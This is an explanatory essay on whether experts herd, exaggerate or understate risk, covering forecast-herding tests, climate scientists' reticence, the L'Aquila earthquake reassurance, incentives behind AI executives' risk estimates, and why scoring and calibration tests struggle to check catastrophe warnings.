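Forecasts can be similar just because forecasters have read the same news, so similarity is poor evidence of herding. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who Herds?*, devised a test that avoids this problem by using the outcome. Their statistic, S, is the average of two shares: the share of forecasts above the consensus when issued that were also above the outcome, and the share of forecasts below the consensus when issued that were also below the outcome.

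Honest forecasters should be too high about as often as too low, whether they are above or below the consensus, so S should be a half. Forecasters who herd publish a forecast between their true estimate and the consensus, so the outcome tends to lie beyond their forecast and S is below a half. Forecasters who anti-herd publish a forecast further from the consensus than their true estimate, so S is above a half. In the growth example, with the public expectation of 2% as the consensus, S would be 0.57 for forecasters competing for a prize and 0.35 for forecasters who halve the weight on their signal to look well informed.

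Averaging the two shares protects the test from events that affect everybody. In an unexpected recession, almost all forecasts are too high, which raises the first share but lowers the second. Habitual optimism cancels out in much the same way.

Bernhardt and colleagues found that American stock analysts anti-herded, meaning that their earnings forecasts overshot the consensus in the direction of their private information. This shows that the forecasts were biased, but overconfident analysts would also produce the same result. The test can therefore distinguish herding from anti-herding, but it can't show whether the bias was strategic or a sincere error.

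Results since then have been mixed, partly because researchers have used different tests. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, a European Central Bank working paper, Allayioti and Garratt applied several to forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar, made between 1995 and 2024. One kind of test checks whether forecasters revise towards the consensus. It indicated herding in 86% of cases with the current month's consensus, but in only 44% with the previous month's. The lower figure is more credible, because forecasters cannot copy a consensus that nobody has published yet, and news that arrives during the month moves everyone's forecasts together. Even 44% may be too high, since a forecaster who corrects a careless outlier will also appear to be herding.

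Tests based on forecast errors produced different results. In one, 51% of cases showed neither herding nor anti-herding, and the rest showed anti-herding more often than herding. The S statistic also indicated anti-herding more often, particularly at longer horizons. Forecasters also overreacted to news, and the effect was statistically significant for one currency at a one-month horizon, five at three months and all nine at six months. Allayioti and Garratt conclude that most of the differences between forecasters reflect differing views and noise. Measures of economic uncertainty made little difference, although one might expect forecasters to herd more when uncertainty is high.

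Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann found anti-herding among people who forecast housing construction in Canada, Japan and the United States. In Canada and the United States, forecasts were less accurate when anti-herding was stronger. Taken together, these results suggest that professional forecasters exaggerate their differences more often than they hide them, but the case of stock analysts in new jobs shows that this depends on the forecaster's situation.

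Forecasters can also move towards other people's forecasts honestly. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied Estimize, a website where users forecast companies' earnings. The more public information users viewed before forecasting, the less weight they gave to their own information. This made their individual forecasts more accurate but the consensus less accurate, because it left out some of what they knew. When the researchers and the website restricted what randomly selected users could see, the consensus improved, and the website switched to collecting forecasts blind. Users need not have misreported anything for this to happen, so an organiser who wants a good average may prefer forecasts that people make before seeing one another's, even if everyone is honest.

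Most of this research concerns single-number forecasts, but some forecasters state a probability for each possible outcome. *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* presents a model in which experts who herd centre their distributions too close together and make them too wide. The inflation forecasters whom Broer and Kohlhas studied made their distributions too narrow. This is evidence against herding as the main distortion in their forecasts, and it fits either overconfidence or a wish to look well informed.

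## Do experts on catastrophic risk exaggerate or understate it?

Researchers may have hundreds of forecasts and outcomes by which to judge an economic forecaster, but only one forecast and no outcome for an expert who warns of a collapsing ice sheet or an uncontrollable AI system. They have therefore had to rely on interviews, leaked conversations and the parts of a prediction that they can check early, such as the first few centimetres of sea-level rise. This evidence has convinced some people that experts exaggerate and others that they understate. Much of it is not evidence of either, because an expert may be honestly wrong, or may say only true things but choose which ones to stress.

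### What climate scientists would not say in public

Hansen (2007), a NASA climate scientist, argued in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* that climate scientists were keeping their worst fears to themselves. He had testified in a lawsuit that car makers brought against California's air-quality regulator. Their lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. He couldn't, although conversations and emails with the relevant scientists had suggested that they were deeply worried.

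Hansen thought that scientists were better rewarded for caution. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called this alarmist as more authoritative, and he believed that they also did better at winning research money. After Hansen's own group published a 1981 paper on the likely effects of fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund the group. This is close to the pressure in Morris's model, where an honest adviser holds back a warning because an alarmist would have given the same one.

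The paper's best evidence of a gap between experts' credences and their reports comes from a 1989 conference, where scientists told a journalist that in a secret ballot most of them would say greenhouse warming had probably arrived. They were bothered that Hansen was telling Congress things "we are reluctant to say ourselves". The evidence is only a few remarks to a reporter, and it shows scientists withholding a view rather than stating a false one. Even so, a politician who judged the risk by counting public warnings would have been misled. Hansen admitted that he did not see how to prove the reticence existed.

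Some scientists may have stayed silent because they had doubts. To illustrate the danger, Hansen supposed that ice sheets would add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that this amount would double every decade. The total over nine decades would be 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 cm, or about 5 metres. Hansen could not prove the doubling time but was confident that it gave a far better estimate than a linear projection. In a 2008 discussion on the climate-science blog RealClimate, contributors who thought very high rates worth considering still objected to presenting such an untested hypothesis as a supported theory. A glaciologist who declined to endorse the 5-metre figure for that reason was reporting honestly.

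### Projections that came out too low

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues proposed in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They reviewed comparisons between the projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and later observations. In its 2001 report, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Summer Arctic sea ice shrank faster than the models had simulated. Global temperature rose by 0.33°C in the 16 years after 1990, in the upper part of the projected range. But a 2008 comparison by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., which Brysse and colleagues cite, found that the IPCC's first report had overestimated both warming and sea-level rise.

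These errors are weak evidence about whether the scientists were honest, because the models represented ice sheets badly and a scientist who believed them would have sincerely reported a figure that was too low. The errors are also not independent, since one process missing from the models can make the projections in several reports wrong.

Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested in an interview with Brysse and colleagues that for many of the IPCC's scenarios scientists' best guesses "were actually worse than those in the report". Taken literally, this is strategic misreporting, because the scientists published figures less alarming than their credences, and Shanklin thought they did it to protect their credibility. But this is one person's impression of a document that many authors had to agree on, and some of them would have disagreed with the result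 even if everyone had been honest.

In 2007, the IPCC chose to leave future changes in the speed of ice flow out of its projections, although satellites had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than in the models. It projected a sea-level rise of 18–59 cm by 2100, while individual scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres. Richard Alley, one of the lead authors, said that they had dug their heels in because they didn't know enough to give an answer. The report disclosed the omission, but Hansen points out that many newspapers reported that the IPCC had lowered its forecast.

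Brysse and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to scientific culture, which values restraint and distrusts emotion. They found the same resistance to drama among geologists in the 1980s. Many were slow to accept that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, even though no industry or government cared about the answer. The example fits their theory but weakens the case for misreporting. If scientists demand more evidence for dramatic claims even when no decision depends on them, their credences in those claims will be too low, so their reports can be too low without being dishonest.

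Fear of raising a false alarm is a more strategic motive for understating risk. In early 1992, NASA scientists found high levels of an ozone-destroying form of chlorine over the Arctic and warned that an ozone hole could open that spring. The late winter was warm and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of wanting to create a panic, and a spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". The warning was an honest forecast that depended on the weather. The reaction to it shows why the hydrologist in the earlier example, who cared only about reputation, would never warn of a flood.

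A writer at RealClimate (2019) was not persuaded by Hansen or by Brysse and colleagues. The writer thought their examples showed a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning, and that the ozone episode was a lesson in stating the conditions attached to a forecast. This account explains the 2007 ice-sheet decision well, but it doesn't explain Shanklin's remark.

Later comparisons suggest that the understatement was smaller and less consistent than it looked in 2013. The IPCC projected in 1996 that sea level would rise by almost 8 cm over the next 30 years, and it rose by 9 cm, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. The projection underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, so its estimate of the other contributions must have been about a centimetre too high. Camargo's *A comparison between regional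 sea-level projections and observations* found that regional projections were too high in some places and too low in others, and that observations fell within the 90% interval over 96% of the ocean.

The newest generation of climate models overstated the rate of warming over the past 55 years by about 25%, according to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*. The IPCC based its latest projections on its own assessment, which was closer to the older models. It had good evidence for this choice, though the choice may look like a preference for less drama. That evidence could still change. IntelliNews' *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, from August 2026, describes a study that puts the short-term warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 2.25°C, against the IPCC's 1.8°C, though the researchers say this needs confirmation.

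### The charge of alarmism

Critics of climate science have long made the opposite accusation, that scientists exaggerate to attract attention and funding. The best systematic evidence on their side comes from *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026), which used language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matched claims from all six IPCC assessments and from ten American and British news outlets. The IPCC's authors write a long technical summary, then lead authors and governments turn it into a short summary for policymakers, which journalists report. The claims moved towards the more severe end of the evidence both in the summary for policymakers and again in the news coverage.

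In *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, Pielke reports results from three language models that scored each pair from −2 (much milder than the source) to +2 (much more severe). In the policymakers' summaries, the average shift was 4–13% of the maximum, or at most about a quarter of a point. News coverage added another 5–9%. The models' scores differed on the size of the shift but not its direction. Pielke calls the findings preliminary because the data are not yet public.

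Galiani and colleagues found that the claims stayed within the IPCC's accepted ranges and that the shift came mostly from emphasizing the larger figures in a range. Pielke agrees that this emphasis requires no misconduct or even intent, but also says that the result "comprehensively refutes" the idea that climate scientists play down their findings. The result does contradict the idea that the IPCC tones things down at every stage. But Galiani and colleagues compared one document with another, and a summary can emphasize the top of a range that is itself too low. Brysse and colleagues instead compared projections with outcomes, and Shanklin compared published figures with what scientists believed. The shift in the policymakers' summaries was largest in the 2007 assessment, which left faster ice flow out of its sea-level figures.

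Pielke also complains that researchers relied too heavily on an implausible scenario of very high emissions and often presented it as "business as usual". A scenario is an assumption about emissions, so using an extreme one isn't a false report, but calling it the expected course is a claim about probability and can mislead. Brysse and colleagues, writing earlier, had counted the fact that emissions had recently been tracking the high-end scenarios as a sign that scientists were too cautious. When the scenario fell out of favour in 2026, President Trump claimed that the IPCC had admitted its projections were wrong. *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*, by Media Matters, a campaign group that opposes conservative media, disputes this. Dropping the scenario doesn't show that anybody misstated how the climate would respond to emissions.

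Governments also influence the wording. Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* that shared nationality between authors and governments can bias the summary for policymakers. They base this on governments' comments on the latest summary about cutting emissions. Scientists may also change their wording before anybody asks them to. A vice-chair of the IPCC says in Science|Business' *Playing semantics risks undermining climate action* that scientists are starting to avoid terms that caused disputes at earlier meetings.

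### The reassurance at L'Aquila

In one Italian case, officials announced an expert opinion that the experts did not give. In early 2009, after months of small tremors, residents of L'Aquila were frightened, partly because a local technician was predicting earthquakes from radon measurements. Members of the national commission on major risks met in the city on 31 March. On 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

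Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. Seismologists do not believe this. A hundred magnitude 4 tremors would release less than 4% of the energy of one magnitude 6.3 earthquake. According to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that a large earthquake like the city's in 1703 was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule it out.

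The officials had decided on the message before they heard the experts' advice. The day before the meeting, police recorded a telephone call in which Guido Bertolaso, the head of the department, described the meeting as a media operation to calm the public and explained that the experts would say a hundred small tremors were better than silence. The recording became public in 2012.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecution argued that they had assessed the risk carelessly and reassured people falsely, though many newspapers abroad reported that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

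The experts' own estimate, that a large earthquake was unlikely but possible, seems to have been honest and was reasonable on the evidence. The official who spoke for them misreported it. The experts can still be criticized for not correcting him in public, because residents had to decide whether to take precautions even if a large earthquake was unlikely. Many families in the area traditionally slept outdoors after a tremor, which is so little trouble that even a very small chance of a large earthquake could justify it. Relatives of some victims testified that the reassurance had persuaded them to stay inside.

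### Who gains from a high or low estimate of AI risk

People who publish probabilities of an AI disaster have incentives both to exaggerate and to understate the risk. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". A figure like that can make a company's products sound powerful and its executives sound responsible, but it can also frighten customers and annoy politicians. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and had come to see them as a political liability.

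Employees often own shares in their company and may want to work in the industry again, which gives them reasons to say little. Campaigners need attention and donations, which a high estimate helps to attract, and they usually want a particular policy too. Academics need their colleagues' respect, so their incentive depends on whether those colleagues find alarm or complacency more embarrassing. These possible motives to misreport don't show that anyone's report differs from their credence.

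### Hype and regulatory capture

On 30 November 2026, Amodei suggested that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside AI companies. Under the plan, companies would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and the government could block training or releases (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture". He argued that the rules would impose fixed costs that big companies can absorb but that make no sense for the many small custom models that businesses use.

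According to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026), Sacks had already accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from startups and open-source models. Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. In October, Sacks objected that a bill written by Anthropic set its threshold too low by covering any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. He expected the bill eventually to cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

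Sacks may be right about who would bear the costs, but that wouldn't show that Amodei misstates the risk. An executive who believes the chance of disaster is 25% could support these rules out of fear, and one who believes it is 2% could support them for profit and still say 25%. We would need evidence of what each executive believes to tell them apart.

The closest thing to such evidence is hearsay. The investor Gavin Baker said in August that trusted contacts had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not personally addressed it. Even if the story is true, it concerns Amodei's commercial expectations and not the probability of a disaster. Baker also complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and making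 business harder. If he is right, that is some reason to doubt that the warnings are advertising, although they could hurt the industry and still help Anthropic against its rivals. Amodei attributes the public's hostility more to a lack of trust than to anyone's warnings.

Costly actions are better evidence of what experts believe than their statements are. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, and that he favoured product liability over a system of government approval. This is a fair challenge to a company that says its own work may be catastrophic. Amodei answers that only a law can make everybody comply. A company that stopped alone would lose its business while its rivals carried on, so its refusal to stop doesn't prove that it disbelieves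 its warnings. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic has pushed back its release schedule and delayed training its next model by six weeks. These delays cost money, but a company might accept them whether its credence in catastrophe was 2% or 25%.

On the day Amodei published the plan, the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for limits. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they have similar commercial interests and had heard one another's warnings for months.

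Sacks has interests too. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), from a watchdog group, describes Sacks as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments who has steered policy to the industry's benefit. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks says concern about AI is "becoming a panic". Sacks may believe this as sincerely as Amodei believes the opposite, and we can't infer Sacks's credence from the investments any more than we can infer Amodei's from Anthropic's revenue.

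### Do insiders understate the risk?

Others suspect AI companies of hiding how worried they are. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in an open letter that AI companies had a lot of non-public information about the risks of their systems and only weak obligations to share it. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and that it gave staff ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. Critics of companies' formal risk reports have similar worries.

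VandeHei and Allen cited reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this. The reporting suggests that some staff are more worried than customers would think from the companies' products and marketing. But the companies had not released those models, and their leaders were publicly asking for limits, so the gap may come from staff and management honestly stating different views.

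An AI company's leader can be candid about the risk from AI in general, where the blame falls on the whole industry, and still play down the risk from the company's next product. The leaders' public warnings are therefore weaker evidence against the charge of understatement than they seem. They are still the main reply to that charge, because a company that wanted to hide the danger would be unlikely to publicize a 25% chance of catastrophe.

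### Tests that could detect misreporting

The scientists who spoke to the journalist in 1989 had in effect proposed a secret ballot as a test, and a version of it would work for AI. Researchers could ask a group of experts for the probability of a precisely defined disaster, after telling a random half that their names would appear beside their answers and the other half that they would be anonymous. Any systematic difference between the halves would be an effect of being named. The test needs many experts because their answers vary widely. If the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, comparing 100 named experts with 100 anonymous ones gives a standard error of 2.8 points, and the test would miss a 5-point distortion more often than not.

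Comparing existing surveys with public statements is a poor way to tell whether experts misreport risk. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median probability for an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%. This is far below Amodei's 25%, but the people and the questions were different, and people with high credences have more reason to speak out. Anonymity also removes only some of the motives for misreporting, since a respondent who wants stricter rules can still exaggerate to raise the published average.

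Private documents can reveal more, as the telephone call about L'Aquila did. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes showed in 2023 that scientists at the oil company Exxon had accurately forecast global warming since the late 1970s, while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. This is stronger evidence of misreporting than anything in the dispute about the IPCC, although it concerns the company's statements, not its scientists'. Similar evidence about AI would be a company's internal probability for a defined event, compared with what its executives told the public in the same month.

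Private statements can also mislead, because an employee may exaggerate to persuade a manager, or may be giving an independent impression instead of a credence. At an event in 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, put the existential risk from AI at more than 50%, but said that 10–20% was a better figure once he took other people's opinions into account. Someone who found only the first figure in a private email might wrongly accuse Hinton of understating the risk in public.

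A change of employer alters an expert's incentives but leaves much of their knowledge the same. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and set off new calls for regulation, Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Even without such suspicions, single departures are hard to interpret because the people who leave are often those who have become more worried. Contracts can also silence people who leave. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of their shares if they criticized the company.

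Researchers would learn more from studying both people who join a company and people who leave one, provided they had asked everyone for a confidential probability beforehand. If people's public probabilities fell when they joined and rose when they left, while their confidential ones stayed the same, it would be hard to explain the change except as strategic misreporting. Researchers could use colleagues who didn't change jobs as a comparison, since a new model or a serious accident could change everyone's mind at once.

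## Why are catastrophe warnings so hard to check afterwards?

It is hard to judge a catastrophe warning by waiting to see whether the disaster happens, for four reasons. The event may be so rare that even a long period without it is weak evidence about its probability. It may be so far off that the expert will not live to see the outcome. The warning may prevent it. If it does happen, there may be nobody left to pay the expert, or the expert may not survive to be paid. The first two problems mostly weaken the reward for honesty, while the last two can make a particular lie the expert's best report.

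### Rare events

Suppose one engineer puts the annual risk that a dam will fail at 1%, and another puts it at 0.1%. A quiet year has a probability of 0.99 if the first is right and 0.999 if the second is, so each quiet year multiplies the odds in favour of the second by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. The number of quiet years needed to favour the lower figure by ten to one is

ln 10 / ln(0.999/0.99) = 2.3026 / 0.00905 ≈ 254.

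Suppose one engineer puts a dam's annual risk of failure at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. Even 254 years without a failure would not refute the first engineer, because a dam with a 1% annual risk has an 8% chance of surviving that long. A single failure would also cancel all the evidence from those years, since failure is ten times as likely at 1% as at 0.1%.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) cites the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that no test separates two exact hypotheses more powerfully than one based on the likelihood ratio. Only more data would therefore help. Watching 254 similar dams for one year would provide the same evidence as watching one dam for 254 years, if the dams fail independently. Warnings of global catastrophe can't be checked this way because there is only one world to observe.

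A proper scoring rule still rewards honesty if it has only a small chance of being applied, as Lehmann (2025) notes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of ways to reward answers that nobody can check. For example, researchers could ask experts whether ten studies would replicate, and score them on the one study that somebody repeats. But the reward for honesty is very small when the event is rare. Under Brier's rule, an engineer who believes the annual chance of failure is 1% but reports 0.1% adds only 0.000081 to the expected annual penalty. The false report also scores better than an honest one in every year without a failure, which the engineer expects to be 99 years in 100.

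Forecasts of how severe an event will be are even harder to check. Brehmer and Strokorb showed in 2019 that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from one that is wrong about the extremes, and Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, proved that using several rules together does not solve the problem. A hydrologist who is excellent on ordinary floods but badly wrong about the worst ones can therefore score almost as well as one who is right about both. Allen and colleagues suggest looking only at events above a high threshold and checking whether they are as frequent and as large as forecast. This is practical for heavy rain in Europe, their example, but not for an event that has never happened.

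### Distant outcomes

As Lehmann says, we may not live to see the outcome of a forecast about 2100. An expert who discounts the future at 3% a year values a payment for accuracy due in 50 years at 23% of its face value. Discounting doesn't change which report earns the most, but it makes the expert's wish to influence today's decision or impress colleagues more likely to outweigh the payment.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens may provide little evidence about which expert's estimate was better. If one expert says a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening by 2100 and another says 1%, reaching 2100 without one favours the second by a likelihood ratio of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to one.

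### Payment only on survival

Lehmann describes a manager who asks for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter, and who pays for the answer when the quarter is over. A bankrupt firm will not pay, so the respondent cares about looking accurate only if the firm survives, and does best to report zero. The same applies to an expert on pandemics who expects money to be worthless after a global catastrophe.

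Brier's rule normally encourages an expert to report honestly, but only because it penalizes a low report if the disaster happens. If nobody scores the forecast after a disaster, an expert with a credence of p who reports q expects a penalty of (1−p)q², which is smallest when q is zero, whatever the expert believes.

If experts have only some chance of being paid after a disaster, they do best to understate its probability, but not to report zero. Lerch and colleagues describe a general result for scores that count some outcomes more than others, which implies that the expert should multiply the honest odds of disaster by the chance of being paid after one. If that chance is 10%, an expert with a credence of 3% does best to report about 0.3%. In Lehmann's ten studies, by contrast, the chance that an answer is scored doesn't depend on whether it is right.

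Paying in advance would solve the problem on paper. Suppose the decision-maker pays the expert 2q − q² now and takes back 2q later if there has been no disaster. The expert's expected gain is

2q − q² − (1−p)2q = 2pq − q² = p² − (q−p)²,

which is highest when q = p. With a unit worth £1,000, an expert who reports 3% receives £59.10 and repays £60 if the world survives. This works only if the expert has time to enjoy the money and the decision-maker can still collect the debt, perhaps decades later.

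### Advice that hides the outcome

Sometimes the advice determines whether anybody learns the truth. If an analyst advises against funding a start-up and investors agree, they never find out whether it would have succeeded. *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara and Dupuis, 2019) models an expert who cares only about seeming able and can exploit this.

Suppose investors think a start-up has a 45% chance of success and will fund anything with a chance of at least 25%. They believe that the expert's private readings are right 80% of the time. The expert gets a favourable reading, which raises the probability of success to 77%. If the expert honestly recommends the start-up, investors will fund it, and there is a 23% chance that they will see the expert proved wrong. If the expert advises against it instead, trusting investors will lower their estimate to 17% and won't fund it.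 They will never see the outcome, so they will still think there is an 83% chance that the expert was right. Since 83% is better than 77%, the expert advises against a start-up that would probably succeed, and investors who understand this learn nothing from the advice.

If the outcome were always visible, this expert could be honest whenever the public's estimate was between 20% and 80%. When a negative recommendation hides the outcome, the range shrinks to between 50% and 80%. This affects unfamiliar projects most, because people start out doubting them.

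A less respected expert can be more credible. Suppose investors think the expert's readings are right only 60% of the time. Advice against the start-up lowers their estimate of its chances only to 35%, so they fund it anyway and find out whether the advice was right. Because investors will learn if the advice was wrong, the expert does best to report a favourable reading honestly. Camara and Dupuis call this the "guru effect".

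Adding a second expert helps if one expert's negative recommendation would have been enough to stop the funding and hide the outcome, because the other expert may recommend funding and so reveal the outcome. But if it takes two negative recommendations to stop the funding, a second expert makes honesty harder, because the two together can hide an outcome that neither could hide alone.

### When the warning prevents the disaster

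For many dangers, acting on a warning makes it harder to check afterwards whether the warning was right. Suppose an engineer warns that a dam has a 50% chance of failing this year, and a critic says there is no danger. If the owner does nothing, a year without a failure is twice as likely on the critic's view as on the engineer's. If the owner makes repairs that remove 90% of any danger, the engineer also expects a year without a failure, with a probability of 95%, so that outcome is only weak evidence against the warning. If the repairs remove all the danger, it is no evidence either way. The engineer can say that the repairs worked, while the critic can still say that they were a waste of money.

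Camara and Dupuis do not discuss disasters, but reversing their model implies that a false warning protects an expert's reputation only if the public already thinks the disaster fairly likely. Suppose the public thinks a dam is 60% likely to fail, its owner will repair it only if the risk is above 50%, and an engineer whose readings are right 70% of the time finds it safe. If the engineer says so, the owner will leave the dam alone, and the engineer will have a 61% chance of being proved right. If the engineer falsely warns of failure, the owner will repair the dam, so nobody will see whether it would have failed, and the public will think it 78% likely that the warning was correct. The engineer therefore warns. But if the public thinks a disaster very unlikely, as with the 3% flood risk earlier, it will still think after a warning that the engineer probably misread the evidence, so hiding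 the outcome gives no protection.

In this version of the model, experts gain from false warnings only when people already believe in the danger. Real audiences may be less careful than the model's audience. If they penalize experts only for visible mistakes, a warning that always leads to prevention can't damage the expert's reputation, but a reassurance that proves wrong can end a career. An expert on a rare catastrophe could then have reason to exaggerate the danger, even though concern for reputation usually pulls experts towards what the public already thinks.

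A catastrophe warning is hard to check afterwards when prevention removes the cause of the danger, as when an owner drains a reservoir or a government bans a dangerous experiment. A flood wall, by contrast, protects a town without stopping the river from rising, so the council can check later whether the water would have come over the old bank. Even after a reservoir is drained, engineers can inspect the dam for cracks or look at what happened to similar dams whose owners ignored the same warning. Policy-makers facing a single global decision find this harder because, as Lehmann points out, they are unlikely to see the consequences of the choice they did not make.

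### Judging forecasters only by disasters

People tend to ask who was right only after a disaster. Lerch and colleagues collected headlines about economists who foresaw the 2008 financial crisis and weather services that missed a storm. They call this problem the "forecaster's dilemma". If forecasts are judged only after disasters, always predicting disaster is a good strategy.

They demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster could know and a larger part that nobody could. One forecaster knew the predictable part and reported it. Another always forecast the long-run average. A third, the "extremist", knew the predictable part but always added 2.5 to it.

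| Forecaster | Average squared error, all outcomes | Average squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist scores best on the extreme cases despite being by far the worst forecaster overall. This is the bankruptcy problem in reverse, since an expert who is scored only if the firm fails does best by reporting a 100% chance of failure. The effect is strongest when events are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the predictable part large enough, the skilled forecaster scored best on the extreme cases too.

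Real comparisons can go wrong in the same way. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI weather models with a leading physics-based one on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model, which raised more false alarms, tended to come out best when only the records that actually occurred were counted. The AI models, which predicted too few extremes, generally did better on measures that also penalized false alarms. Each kind of measure therefore favoured a different kind of error. Even the measures that include false alarms aren't neutral, since one of them penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss.

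Denrell and Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They studied forecasts of interest rates and inflation in *The Wall Street Journal*, and according to Warwick Business School, the experts who were famous for a bold success had the worst long-run records.

Decision-makers can check an expert's warnings if they keep every forecast, including the false alarms, and group the forecasts by the probability the expert stated, not by the outcome. They can then see whether floods followed about 10% of the forecasts in which the expert gave a 10% chance of flooding.

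### Passing a test without knowing anything

A forecaster is "calibrated" if, over the long run, events happen about as often as the forecasts say they will, so that it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that someone who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated, whatever the weather does, by choosing forecasts at random in the right way.

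A later review, *Calibration* (2011), explains the proof as a game between the forecaster and Nature. If the forecaster knew the probabilities Nature was using, he could pass by reporting them. The minimax theorem, which applies to games where one side's gain is the other's loss, then implies that a single random strategy lets him pass whatever Nature does. In 2003, Sandroni extended the result to any test that is decided in a finite time and that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would almost certainly pass.

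Calibration tests are also poor protection against informed experts. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that such an expert can pass a calibration test while combining different honest forecasts into one. Suppose a flood adviser's credence is 3% in half of all years and 9% in the other half. Reporting 6% every year is perfectly calibrated. A council that takes precautions when the reported risk is above 5% would then take them every year, but honest reports would lead it to take them in only half of all years.

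Later researchers restored useful tests by changing the conditions. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) require the expert to submit a complete theory in advance, giving a probability for every possible sequence of events. No random strategy is then safe against every sequence. But they do not claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail, and Foster and Vohra warn that failure can take an extremely long time. Other tests accept only certain kinds of theory, or would take an unrealistic amount of computing to cheat.

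Comparing experts also helps. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008) checks whether each expert remains calibrated given the others' forecasts. An expert who knows the true probabilities always passes, and the others fail in all but a small set of cases. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart recommend the Brier score over calibration alone because it also rewards experts for telling risky occasions from safe ones. Under that score, the flood adviser who always said 6% would lose to a calibrated adviser who could tell them apart.

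*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang 2023, revised December 2026) treats expertise as the ability to find things out. In its proposed contract, the expert receives a payment, names the least likely outcome and pays a penalty if it happens. If two outcomes look equally likely, a £4 study might cut the expert's chance of naming the wrong one from 50% to 37.5%. With a payment of £36 and a penalty of £80, an expert who does the study expects to make £2, while a charlatan who cannot do it expects to lose £4 and declines. A charlatan who is confident about the outcome may still accept, and Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can deter charlatans for every belief they might hold.

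All these tests need at least one outcome, and most need many. For catastrophes that nobody can observe repeatedly, researchers have compared experts' answers with each other instead.

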